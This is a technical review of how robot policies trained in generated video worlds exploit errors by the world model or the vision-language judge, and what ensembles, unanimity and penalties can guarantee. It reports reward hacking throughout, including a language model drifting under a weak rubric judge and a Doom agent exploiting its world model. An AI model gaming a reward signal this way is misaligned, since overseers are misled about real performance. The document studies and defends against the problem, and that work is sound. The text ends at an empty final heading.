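# Protecting reward judgments from errors in generated training worlds

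## How a policy is rewarded in a generated world, and how errors earn reward

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making actions that led to high scores more likely. The model that chooses the actions is the *policy*. In robotics, the policy usually runs on a physical robot or in a hand-built physics simulator. Several research groups now use a third setting, a *world model*, which is a learned model that predicts what a camera would record after a given action. In most of the work covered here, the world model is a video generator that takes robot actions as input. When the policy acts only on generated frames, the result is an *imagined rollout*, which another model, the *judge*, turns into a reward.

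Some mistakes by the world model or the judge produce reward. The world model can generate a video of a success that the policy's actions would not have achieved in reality, or the judge can misread the video as showing a success. A rollout is a *false success* if it counts as a success in training but the same actions would have failed in the real environment.

Researchers accept this risk because training on physical robots is so demanding. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as serial, slow and dependent on people to monitor the arm and reset the scene. Training in a generated world also works, at least some of the time. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy trained on three human demonstrations per task and improved it using only generated video. Its average success rate on a physical arm rose from 50.0%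 to 71.7% over four tasks, with 30 trials each. Those trials measure only the finished policy, so they don't show how many false successes went into its training.

### One training step

As an example, suppose a robot arm is at a table with a block and an open box, and its instruction is "put the block in the box". The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It has usually been trained first to imitate recordings of people steering the arm, and then with reinforcement learning. The steps below follow Wang and colleagues' system.

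1. The loop starts from one real image of the scene and the instruction.
2. The policy outputs a chunk of eight consecutive actions. It samples them with some randomness, so that repeated attempts differ.
3. The world model generates the eight frames that should follow from those actions. The policy then acts on the generated frames, the world model continues the video, and so on to the end of the attempt. No new real image enters after the first.
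4. The judge is Qwen3-VL, an off-the-shelf vision-language model (VLM), meaning a model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It receives the finished video and the task description, and has to answer Success or Failure. Wang and colleagues sample five answers and give a reward of 1 only if at least four are Success. Otherwise the reward is 0.
5. Eight attempts from the same starting point form a group, and the group's rewards determine the update to the policy.

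The rule for that last step is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group. Actions from attempts that beat the group's average become more likely, actions from the rest become less likely, and a cap limits how far one update can move the probabilities. In symbols, the advantage A of attempt i with reward R_i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

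where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose one attempt in eight earns the reward. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the rewarded attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4. If four attempts earn it, each gets only +1. A success therefore counts for most when it is rare, and a lone false success among seven genuine failures gets the strongest push that a group of eight allows. Oddly, a judge that passed all eight attempts would do less damage: the group would contain no comparison, and Wang and colleagues discard such groups.

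Other systems follow the same steps with different components. *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small image classifier as the judge and applies it to every generated frame, so one misclassified frame is enough to earn reward. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method from which GRPO borrows its cap. Yang and colleagues use a judge that estimates task progress from the images instead of giving a final verdict. The advantage of an action chunk is the average estimate over the predicted frames minus the estimate for the current frame. Such a judge can reward false progress as well as false success. *VLAW* (2026) uses a learned reward model to select successful rollouts from a batch of imagined ones as extra training examples.

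Many of these studies report results on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Four of its suites recur, with ten tasks in each: Spatial (new arrangements of objects), Object (new objects), Goal (new goals) and Long (long sequences of steps). LIBERO is an ordinary simulator whose software tracks the state of the scene, so it can report success exactly. Researchers use it in place of the real environment, training the policy in the world model and then running it in LIBERO to see how often it succeeds. This test takes few resources, but "real" in such a paper often refers to another simulation, and a grasp that holds in LIBERO might still slip on a physical arm.

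### Judge error and generator error

Suppose the arm hovers over the table and never touches the block. The world model renders this correctly, but the judge still outputs Success, perhaps because the gripper, block and box overlap in the camera view. This is a *judge error*, an incorrect judgment of what the frames show.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows a judge's errors in isolation, because its frames came from an ordinary simulator rather than a world model. For a task in which an arm picks up a can and puts it in its place, the researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips, each running from the start to some later moment. Qwen3-VL, judging with a generic prompt, passed 26.1% of the clips in which the arm had not yet finished. It often reported success as soon as the gripper lifted the object. Since every clip came from a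 demonstration that eventually succeeded, the figure measures premature verdicts and may not match the rate at which the judge would pass a failed attempt. On another task, fitting a nut, the researchers trained a policy on the judge's rewards alone, and the rewards rose although the policy never completed the task.

Now suppose the gripper closes on a corner of the block. The video shows the block rise, travel and land in the box, and the judge answers Success, which is correct based on the video. On a real table, the block would have slipped out. This is *generator error*, where the frames show an outcome that the same actions would not produce in reality. Researchers often call it hallucination, which *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines as a "systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes". The paper's example is a grasp like this one, which succeeds in the generated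 frames but fails on execution.

Generated video can be smooth and still wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, separates the temporal coherence of a video from the consistency of the world it depicts. The video of the slipping block is temporally coherent, but the world it depicts is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues describe a cruder error, "ghosting", in which the world model relies too heavily on the first frame and an object that the arm has already moved reappears where it started. In the running example, the block would be in the box and back on the table at the same time.

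The two errors can be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues took a rollout of the LIBERO task "pick up the bbq sauce and place it in the basket" that the judge had passed, and regenerated the video from the same actions with fresh random noise. The judge labeled the new video Failure. The researchers conclude that the first success was a hallucination. That is the most likely explanation, but if the judge's answers are also sampled randomly, its verdict on a borderline video could have changed. Running the actions in LIBERO would show whether they complete the task.

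It matters whether an error comes from the world model or the judge, because fixing one leaves the other's errors in place. Two of the LIBERO suites in the same study seem to show this. With a world model that had never seen the Object suite, training raised the policy's success rate there by 0.8 points. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on 500 rollouts from the suite and kept the same judge, the gain was 33.4 points. On the Goal suite, the same fix raised the gain only from 8.0 to 11.2 points. They attribute this to the judge, which had performed badly on Goal when they tested it on recorded LIBERO rollouts with known outcomes.

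The paper's own baseline weakens this reading. A policy trained in the LIBERO simulator on about 2,500 episodes, with exact rewards and no judge, gained 32.4 points on Object and only 13.0 on Goal, so Goal may simply be harder to improve on. The Object result is safer evidence than the Goal result, because there the world model changed and the judge did not.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

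A researcher can use the world model passively by recording some of the arm's actions, generating the video that should follow, and comparing it with what happened. Sometimes the video shows the arm dropping a block that it actually held, and sometimes the reverse, so over many recordings the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The mistakes are much less likely to cancel when a policy is trained on the same world model, for three reasons.

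The world model generates each new stretch of video from frames it has already generated, so a small early error, such as a block two centimetres out of place, carries into everything after it. Jiang and colleagues measured this in the WoVR world model using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Compared with held-out recordings, LPIPS rose from 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames to 0.063 for 256 and 0.091 for 512. To limit this, Yang and colleagues chain at most two imagined action chunks from one real starting state.

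The policy also moves away from the world model's training data, which came from demonstrations and earlier versions of the policy. Every update changes which actions the policy favours, so the world model has to predict the consequences of actions that were rare or absent in that data. In World4RL, Jiang and colleagues treat such actions as inevitable and limit them by capping the standard deviation of the policy's action distribution at 1, where common practice allows about 7.4. The cap keeps the policy closer to the training data but presumably restricts what it can discover.

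I think selection causes most of the harm. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the policy grips the block properly in 98% of attempts, and a proper grip succeeds 40% of the time both in reality and in the world model. In the other 2% it merely brushes the block's edge, which never works in reality but which the world model renders as a success 60% of the time. In a passive comparison, the scored success rate is 40.4% and the true rate is 39.2%, so most people would call the world model accurate. But if the policy is then trained in that world model, brushing the edge earns reward more often than gripping properly, so each update makes it more common. If nothing intervenes, the policy ends up brushing the edge every time, with a scored success rate of 60% and a true rate of zero. The difference between the two rates is the *exploitation gap*, which has grown from 1.2 to 60 percentage points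 without any change in the world model.

If the world model turned failures into successes at random, whatever the arm did, no action would earn the false reward more often than another. Learning would be noisier and slower, but the policy would have nothing to exploit. The policy can exploit errors that depend on its own choices, and most video-quality scores can hide these errors completely because they average over recorded actions.

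### Agents in open-ended generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model to play video games through a keyboard-and-mouse interface. The team also trained it inside Genie 3, a DeepMind world model that generates explorable scenes in real time. A separate Gemini model scored the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The team had adjusted the scoring prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired recordings. Google DeepMind (2025), in its *SIMA 2* announcement, calls the result an "estimated reward".

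After training in urban scenes, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks in natural scenes. These rubric scores cannot distinguish an agent that navigates better from one that produces videos the judge rates more highly. In ASKA, a commercial survival game, the SIMA Team had an independent check. They instructed the trained agent by hand and watched it get further through the game's technology tree than the original agent had. A generated candy store has no technology tree and no real counterpart, so it is not obvious what to compare it with to find a generator error.

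### Which error each defence can reach

An *ensemble* of judges combines the scores of several models or treats their disagreement as a warning. It addresses only judge error, because if the video wrongly shows the block safely in the box, every judge can read the video correctly and still reward a false success. An ensemble of world models can help detect generator error, since its members may render the slipping grasp differently. An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the reward where a model's estimated reliability is poor, and it addresses errors only in the model whose reliability is estimated. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates the reliability of the generated rollout, so it does not address judge error. *Consistency checks* test whether the generated frames agree on geometry or motion, over time or between camera views. They can catch the block that is in two places at once but will tend to miss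 the smooth, plausible, wrong grasp. A *held-out judge*, whose score is never used in training, can expose a policy that has learned to exploit the training judge, provided the two judges do not make the same errors. However, it scores the same generated video, so it does little to detect generator error. *Re-verification* checks a sample of imagined successes using a person, a real robot or a classical simulator. Replaying the actions on a robot tests for both errors, whereas a person who only watches the generated video will mostly catch the judge's mistakes. The sample tends to be small because imagined training is meant to save robot time.

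## How exploitation is measured

To test a defence, researchers need to measure how much exploitation remains with it in place. One measure is the exploitation gap, the difference between the scored and true success rates. Another is the *false-success share*, the fraction of rewarded rollouts that are false successes. The share takes more work to compute than the gap, because someone has to establish whether each rewarded rollout's actions would have succeeded in reality. However, it is closer to what matters in training, since the policy learns from individual rewards.

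### A fixed judge and a moving policy

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 imagined rollouts, and the actions in 300 of them would succeed in reality. The judge passes all 300. It also passes 35 of the 700 failures (5%), either because it misread the frames or because the frames were wrong. The policy receives 335 rewards, of which 35 are false, so the false-success share is about 10%. The scored success rate is 33.5% and the true rate is 30%, a gap of 3.5 points.

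As training continues, the policy shifts towards kinds of failure that pass more easily, until 40% of its failures pass. It still succeeds 300 times in 1,000, but 280 failures now also earn reward, so 280 of 580 rewards (48%) are false and the gap between the scored and true success rates is 28 points. A researcher who watched only the scored rate would see it rise from 33.5% to 58% and might well conclude that training was working.

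A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of rollouts does not bound exploitation, because training changes which rollouts the policy produces. In the example, the judge model does not change. It is right on 96.5% of a fixed, labelled set of the policy's early rollouts, and would score the same on that set after training, but it is right on only 72% of the rollouts the policy now produces. A bound would need a limit on how far the policy can move. If no kind of rollout became more than twice as common as in the fixed set, false successes could at most double, from 3.5% to 7% of all rollouts, whereas in the example they grow eightfold, to 28%.

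The false-success share also depends on how good the policy is. If s is the true success rate, f the fraction of failures that the judge passes and h the fraction of successes that it passes, then

share = (1 − s)f / (sh + (1 − s)f)

With the original judge (f = 5%, h = 100%) and a weak policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the share of rewards that are wrong is already 49% before any drift, although the gap is under 5 points. So about half the rewards can be wrong even when the gap is small, and this is most likely on hard tasks, where the policy has the most to learn.

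*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar drift in language models. A small Qwen model was trained to answer medical questions, and a judge model rewarded it according to which criteria on a list each answer met. A panel of three stronger models, which never supplied any reward, checked the judge's verdicts. On answers from before training, the weaker of the two judges tested credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in about 10% of its verdicts, and the stronger judge did so in about 5%. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers measured what fraction of the criteria newly credited by the judge were rejected by the whole panel. This fraction rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

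The 10% and the 39% are not comparable, since one is a share of all verdicts and the other a share of only those that had just changed. Part of the rise may also come from genuine improvements running out, which would leave mostly errors among the new credits. But the policy trained on the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

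### Whether the generated rollout ends as the real one would

A gap of zero does not mean that there are no false successes. The judge and the world model can also turn a real success into an apparent failure, and these missed successes offset the false ones:

gap = (false successes − missed successes) / all rollouts

A stricter requirement is *outcome preservation*, which means that a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would have. The term comes from *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour.

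In *GE-Sim 2.0*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on a physical two-armed robot and inside their world model, on six tasks such as pouring water and folding towels, with 20 real episodes per task. The success rates agreed to within one percentage point, but only 81% of individual episodes ended the same way in both. False successes and missed successes nearly cancelled in the average, but they would not cancel in training, where each false success earns reward that a missed success does not take away. Some of the 19% may be due to chance, because the policy chose its actions afresh in the world model, and a second real attempt could also have ended differently.

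Correlation is even weaker evidence. WoVR+, a successor to the WoVR system, tested two policies on each of three tasks, running each policy 120 times per task in the world model and 120 times on the real robot. Across the six policy-task pairs, the imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97, but it would be just as high if every imagined rate were 30 points too high. The tests also took place before reinforcement learning, when neither policy had had a chance to exploit the world model.

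For choosing between policies, a constant error is harmless, and the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reflects this. Write J(π) for the real value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its value in the world model. The world model is exploitable if some pair of policies has

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that the policy that is worse in reality looks better in the world model. A world model that added 20 points to every policy would have a gap of 20 and would not be exploitable. The arm that either grips a block or brushes its edge is the opposite case. The gap was tiny before training, but brushing scored higher than gripping in the world model and never worked in reality. One such pair proves that a world model is exploitable, while comparing a handful of policies and finding no reversal proves very little.

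Reward hacking is defined the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two environments. The paper proves that any exploited world model can be redescribed as reward hacking in the real environment, but the reverse is not always true. This fits the practical difficulty of distinguishing generator errors from judge errors using only the scores.

### Three ways to test a judge

Wan and colleagues find three measures of a judge's own error in the robotics literature.

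The most common measure is agreement with human labels on a fixed set of rollouts. It does not show what happens under training, and the agreement rate holds only for the kind of rollout tested. Papers also rarely report a confidence interval or how often the human labels are wrong. The judge in *GE-Sim 2.0* was right on 87% of recorded real videos and 79% of generated rollouts. Qiu and colleagues attribute the eight-point gap to flaws in the generated video. However, the 87% is based on 120 recorded episodes, so its margin of error is about six points either way, and on towel folding the judge did slightly better on generated video. Better statistics would not help with generator error, because a judge can agree perfectly with people who watched the same generated video and still reward a grasp that would slip in reality.

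Another measure, which takes more compute, is the performance of a policy trained on the judge's rewards. Wan and colleagues regard this as the quantity that matters, and note that few papers report it together with an agreement rate for the same judge. It is the hardest measure to interpret, because much besides the judge affects the policy's performance.

The remaining measure is how the judge behaves under reward hacking, when a policy or search procedure looks for inputs that score well without succeeding. The survey by Wan and colleagues found very little evidence on this. Developers report the robustness of their own reward models, and no shared benchmark tests several judges for exploitability. The survey proposes a protocol much like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used. At each checkpoint, researchers would collect the rollouts that the training judge passed, show them to a panel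 of judges that the policy never trained on, and report the fraction that the panel rejects. This would expose a policy that had learned to exploit one judge, but the panel, like any held-out judge, would miss errors it shares with the training judge and most generator errors.

### What a paper could report

The survey ends with nine metrics that would make claims about judges comparable. Five apply directly to generated rollouts, and the example of 1,000 rollouts shows how they work.

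| Metric | How to compute it | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout type | State where the labelled rollouts came from: people steering the robot, a script, or the policy under test | The 96.5% accuracy applies only to the policy's early rollouts |
| Error rate by type | Report false positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels behind each | The judge passes 35 of 700 failures and misses none of 300 successes |
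| Proxy gain that transfers | Divide the gain in score under a held-out panel by the gain under the training judge | The training score rises 24.5 points and true success does not rise, so an error-free reference gives 0 |
| Judge error over training | Label rollouts from the first and last checkpoints in the same way and compare the error rates | Error rises from 3.5% to 28% of verdicts |
| False positives under search | Search for inputs that the judge wrongly passes | The search should find the failures that pass easily before the policy does |

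When the rollouts are generated, a panel can read every frame correctly and still confirm a proxy gain that isn't real. Suppose all the false successes in the example came from the world model, which generated convincing video of a block landing in the box. The panel would confirm the whole gain and give a ratio of 1, even though the policy had not improved. The ratio is 0, as in the table, only if the reference is the outcome of running the policy's actions on a robot or in a simulator.

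Researchers could report several of these numbers from data they already have. Searching for false positives requires new work, and as of the survey's cut-off in early July 2026, nobody in robotics had done it for a learned judge. Even the simpler checks are sometimes missing. Wan and colleagues audited thirteen datasets and evaluation systems. For two that use a VLM to score rollouts from a world model, they found that nobody had measured the judge's error on generated rollouts.

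### Gaps that researchers have measured

In the peer-reviewed paper *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured the gap between a policy's score in a world model and its score in the real environment. They used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained a small policy entirely inside it. The world model also predicted when the player died, so there was no separate judge. A setting called *temperature* controlled how much randomness went into each predicted frame.

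| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost to the limit in the world model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. It had found ways of moving that stopped the generated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that nothing in the real game allows this. Raising the temperature made the world model harder to manipulate. Scores varied a lot between runs at the higher temperatures (the score of 1,092 has a standard deviation of 556), so small differences there mean little, but the gap of nearly 1,900 steps between the world model and the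 real game at the lowest temperature is too large to be noise.

The gap between predicted and actual returns is small in some settings. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, acts, and then plans again from the new situation. Its predicted and actual returns were close on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, tested with three random seeds and ten episodes per seed. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and to constant replanning, which corrects the model's mistakes. Neither safeguard applies to a policy trained on long imagined rollouts.

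*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a more recent measurement. It studies DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on rollouts imagined inside it. The world model also predicts the rewards, so again there is no separate judge. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Rewards were sparse, meaning the agent almost never received any from real experience. Over five seeds, the paper compared the average imagined reward during training with the average reward in the agent's store of real experience. At 500,000 environment steps, the imagined reward was 1.50 and the real reward was 0.030, a ratio of about 50. The agent's return when tested in the maze stayed below 0.05.

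The difference between imagined and real reward is a better sign of growing exploitation than their ratio. Khassanov's figures give the same ratio of 50 at 100,000 steps, when the imagined reward was only 0.10, so the ratio mostly reflects how close to zero the real reward was. The difference rose from about 0.1 to 1.5. The stored experience came partly from earlier versions of the policy, so the test return is the fairer comparison. When Khassanov switched to a maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05, which suggests that exploitation is worst where real feedback is scarce. Khassanov also claims a roughly fourteenfold reduction from three proposed fixes, but that number is a model's prediction, not an experimental result. I would treat the study as a plausible illustration from one agent and one kind of maze.

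### Why final success is indirect evidence

Most papers on training in generated worlds report the success rate of the finished policy. A higher rate under a defence doesn't show that exploitation fell, because a policy can improve while exploitation gets worse. If real success rose from 40% to 60% while imagined success rose from 45% to 90%, the gap between them would grow from 5 points to 30. The final success rate is useful for detecting a policy that learns only to exploit the judge, like the one Gumbsch and colleagues trained to fit a nut, but much less useful for detecting exploitation in a policy that also learns some of the task.

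A policy's final success rate can be a poor guide to how many false rewards it received in training. Wang and colleagues trained one policy in a fine-tuned world model, with a fallible VLM as judge, and it reached an average success rate of 66.0% on LIBERO. They trained another in the LIBERO simulator, where exact rewards rule out false successes, and it reached 58.8%. The first policy probably did better because imagined rollouts are easier to generate, so it could learn from many more of them.

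In the Doom experiment, a temperature of 1.30 almost closed the gap but produced a worse player (753) than a temperature of 1.00 (868), which had a gap of 277. The scores are so noisy that this ordering could be luck. A defence can similarly be too strict. If it withholds reward from genuine successes along with false ones, the false-success share may fall while the policy learns more slowly.

*HaWMPO* is a typical case, because its method specifically targets hallucination. Its policy averaged 63.7% on three LIBERO suites, 15.0 points above the policy it started from and 6.9 points above WMPO, a plainer world-model method. Learning from fewer hallucinated successes could explain these gains, but so could steadier or more cautious updates. The lead over WoVR was only 2.8 points, and the WoVR result came from a reproduction that trained the world model once and kept it fixed, unlike the full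 original pipeline. Plotting imagined and real success together during training would give more direct evidence, especially if compared with the same plot for a run without the defence.

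## Theory: what combining judges and penalising uncertainty can guarantee

Final success rates are a poor measure of exploitation, so this section works out what ensembles of judges and uncertainty penalties could achieve even if they worked as intended. The mathematics is short, and most of it predates video world models. The guarantee for ensembles requires the judges to make different mistakes, and the guarantee for penalties requires the penalty to be large wherever the model is wrong. Generated video can easily break both conditions.

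### Averaging the judges' scores

Take k judges that each score a rollout, and treat each score as the truth plus an error. Let every error have mean zero and variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If the reward is the average of the k scores, the variance of its error is

(1/k²) × (k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²) = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The bracket is the sum of the k individual variances and the k(k − 1) covariances between different judges, where each covariance equals r·s². Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/k towards zero but doesn't change r, so the variance never falls below r·s².

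| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 3 | 0.33 s² | 0.60 s² | 0.87 s² |
| 5 | 0.20 s² | 0.52 s² | 0.84 s² |
| 20 | 0.05 s² | 0.43 s² | 0.81 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 s² | 0.80 s² |

Averaging five judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.8, averaging cuts the variance by only 16%, and adding fifteen more judges barely helps. The number of effective judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), is how many independent judges would reduce the variance by the same amount as k correlated ones. For five judges at r = 0.8, it is about 1.2.

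Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of similar judges would raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

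Kohli's judges read the same sentences as the people who set the correct answers, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to generator error. For judges of generated video, each judge's error is the sum of the generator error g, which is the same for every judge, and that judge's own misreading m. If the misreadings are independent of each other and of g, the variance of the averaged error is

Var(g) + Var(m)/k

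Using judges from different developers may make their misreadings less alike, but it can't reduce Var(g). Only changing the frames can do that.

### Requiring every judge to agree

A researcher could instead reward a rollout only if all the judges pass it. To see what this gains, consider only the rollouts that would fail in reality. Say that in 4% of them the world model generates a success so convincing that every judge accepts it, and that each judge independently misreads 6% of the rest. One judge passes

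0.04 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 9.8%

of failures. Two unanimous judges pass 4.3%, and three pass 4.0%. A hundred judges would also pass 4.0%, because judges that read the same frames cannot outvote a generator error.

Requiring the judges to be unanimous also increases the share of false successes that come from the world model, from 41% with one judge to nearly all with three. The policy can then raise its reward through false successes only by finding more of the world model's mistakes, which would push the 4% up.

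Requiring unanimity also rejects some genuine successes. If each judge independently misses 10% of real successes, three unanimous judges pass only 73% of them. For a policy that succeeds 30% of the time, going from one judge to three would cut the false-success share from 20% to 11%, but it would also cut the fraction of rollouts that earn a deserved reward from 27% to 22%. That is probably a good trade in most settings, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall from 6% to 0.02% in independent misreadings.

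Assuming that judges' misreadings are independent is also optimistic. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Sampling several answers from a single judge, as Wang and colleagues do when they require four Success answers out of five, probably gives even less protection. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one language model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

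Chen also gives the general form of the unanimity calculation. If all m models fail together on a fraction π of questions, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α, they are all wrong on

π + (1 − π)α^m

of them. As m grows this falls to π and stops. More awkwardly, Chen proves that with three or more judges, π and the all-wrong rate cannot be worked out from how often pairs of judges fail together. A toy case shows why. Three judges are each wrong on half the videos, and every pair is uncorrelated. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of videos. But if the number of wrong judges is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally common, each judge is still wrong half the time, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong on 25%. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

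On 17 of 330 competition maths questions (5.2%), all 67 language models were wrong. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. For a panel of video judges, it is better to measure the joint failure rate directly, by collecting rollouts whose actions failed on a robot or in a simulator and counting how many of them every judge passes.

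### When the policy searches for high scores

The variance formula describes a typical rollout, whereas training favours the rollouts with the highest scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this kind of selection. They had language models in mind, so their judges score written responses to a prompt, but the mathematics applies to any numerical scores. They write judge j's score for a candidate as

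score_j = q + b_j + e_j

where q is the candidate's true quality, b_j is a constant bias of that judge on that prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between candidates. The biases inflate every candidate equally and don't affect which one wins. The errors e_j do.

Now draw N candidates, average the judges' scores and keep the candidate with the highest average. Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement of the winner ≤ b̄ + √(2v ln N)

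expected quality lost against the best candidate ≤ 2√(2v ln N)

where b̄ is the average bias and v limits the spread of the averaged error. The assumption is that the error is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. If the judges' errors really are normal, v is just s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

The winner's averaged error cannot exceed the largest averaged error among the N candidates. For any t > 0, the sub-Gaussian assumption bounds the expected value of that largest error by (ln N)/t + tv/2, and minimising over t gives √(2v ln N). The quality bound has a factor of two because a worse candidate can win only if its error exceeds the best candidate's by at least the quality lost, and that difference is at most the range from the smallest error to the largest.

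With s² = 1 and eight candidates, the square-root term is 2.04 for one judge, 0.91 for five independent judges and 1.87 for five judges at r = 0.8. Going from eight candidates to 1,024 multiplies all three figures by 1.8. So if the assumption holds, searching over many candidates does limited damage, and the benefit of an ensemble depends mostly on the correlation between judges.

### What disagreement can reveal

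Afrin and Shihab also examine how useful disagreement between judges is as a warning. They define it as the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. If the judges have no individual biases, the expected disagreement is

s²(1 − r)(k − 1)/k

which is exactly s² minus the variance of the averaged error. Five judges at r = 0 have a disagreement of 0.80 s² and an averaged error of 0.20 s², and at r = 0.8 the figures are 0.16 s² and 0.84 s². For judges of a given individual accuracy, then, the panel that agrees more closely is the worse one. Disagreement measures precisely the errors that averaging already reduces.

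The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a rollout 0.9, the rollout may be good, or it may be bad and every judge may have overrated it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab's proof adds any such shared amount to the true quality and subtracts it from every judge's error. The scores stay the same, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality.

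The outside measure can also be noisy. Auditing the panel against one reference with error variance τ² adds τ² to the apparent variance of the judges' averaged error, and this looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this extra variance by comparing the errors measured against two references, provided the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

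With video judges, the audit has the opposite problem and understates the panel's shared error. A held-out judge's score contains the same generator error g as the panel's scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels g. Adding a second held-out judge as a reference does not help, because its score also contains g.

Afrin and Shihab's experiments support the theory in a limited way. In simulations with normally distributed errors, across 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, no average exceeded its bound. The bound on lost quality was very loose, as the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it. They also tested five real reward models on school-level maths problems, choosing among up to 32 answers from a small language model. The five-judge average picked a correct answer about 3 points more often than single judges did (interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it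 overstated the quality of its chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores, including subtracting a penalty for disagreement, clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. The small model solved only 3% of the problems it attempted, so these differences rest on few correct answers.

### Whether the bounds cover video judges

Among video systems, the filter in VLAW matches this analysis most closely. It uses a reward model to pick successful rollouts from a batch that one policy produced. An ensemble could replace the reward model, but the assumption about large errors would still fit poorly, because a false success is rare and is the largest possible error.

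Imagine a batch of 32 rollouts that would all fail on the robot. The world model turns each one into a convincing success with probability 4%, and every judge scores the convincing ones 1 and the others 0. The average error is 0.04 and its variance is 0.0384. Using that variance as v gives a bound of

0.04 + √(2 × 0.0384 × ln 32) = 0.56

But the chance that at least one of the 32 is a convincing false success is 1 − 0.96³² = 73%, so the winner's score is overstated by 0.73 on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the variance is not a valid v for errors of this shape. Afrin and Shihab warn that a measured variance alone does not justify the assumption. The smallest valid v here is about 0.145, which gives a bound of 1.04, too loose to be useful because the score cannot exceed 1.

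The guarantee is harder to extend to training over many updates. One version of the theorem lets each new candidate depend on earlier scores, as long as the averaged error, given everything that came before, still has mean zero and the same limit on large errors. A policy that has learned to brush the block's edge breaks this condition, because the errors in its scores now lean towards false success. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover policies that keep changing in response to the judges in this way. Most training loops in this field therefore fall outside the guarantee.

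They also propose replacing the assumption with a measurement, using pairs of candidates with outside quality scores to put a safe upper limit on the variance. On a real maths task with 80 pairs, the resulting certificate was valid but useless. The measured variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs was about 0.61, so in all 855 configurations the bound was no tighter than the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs. For a robot policy, this would mean checking 200,000 rollouts, which might be feasible in a simulator but not on a physical arm.

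### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

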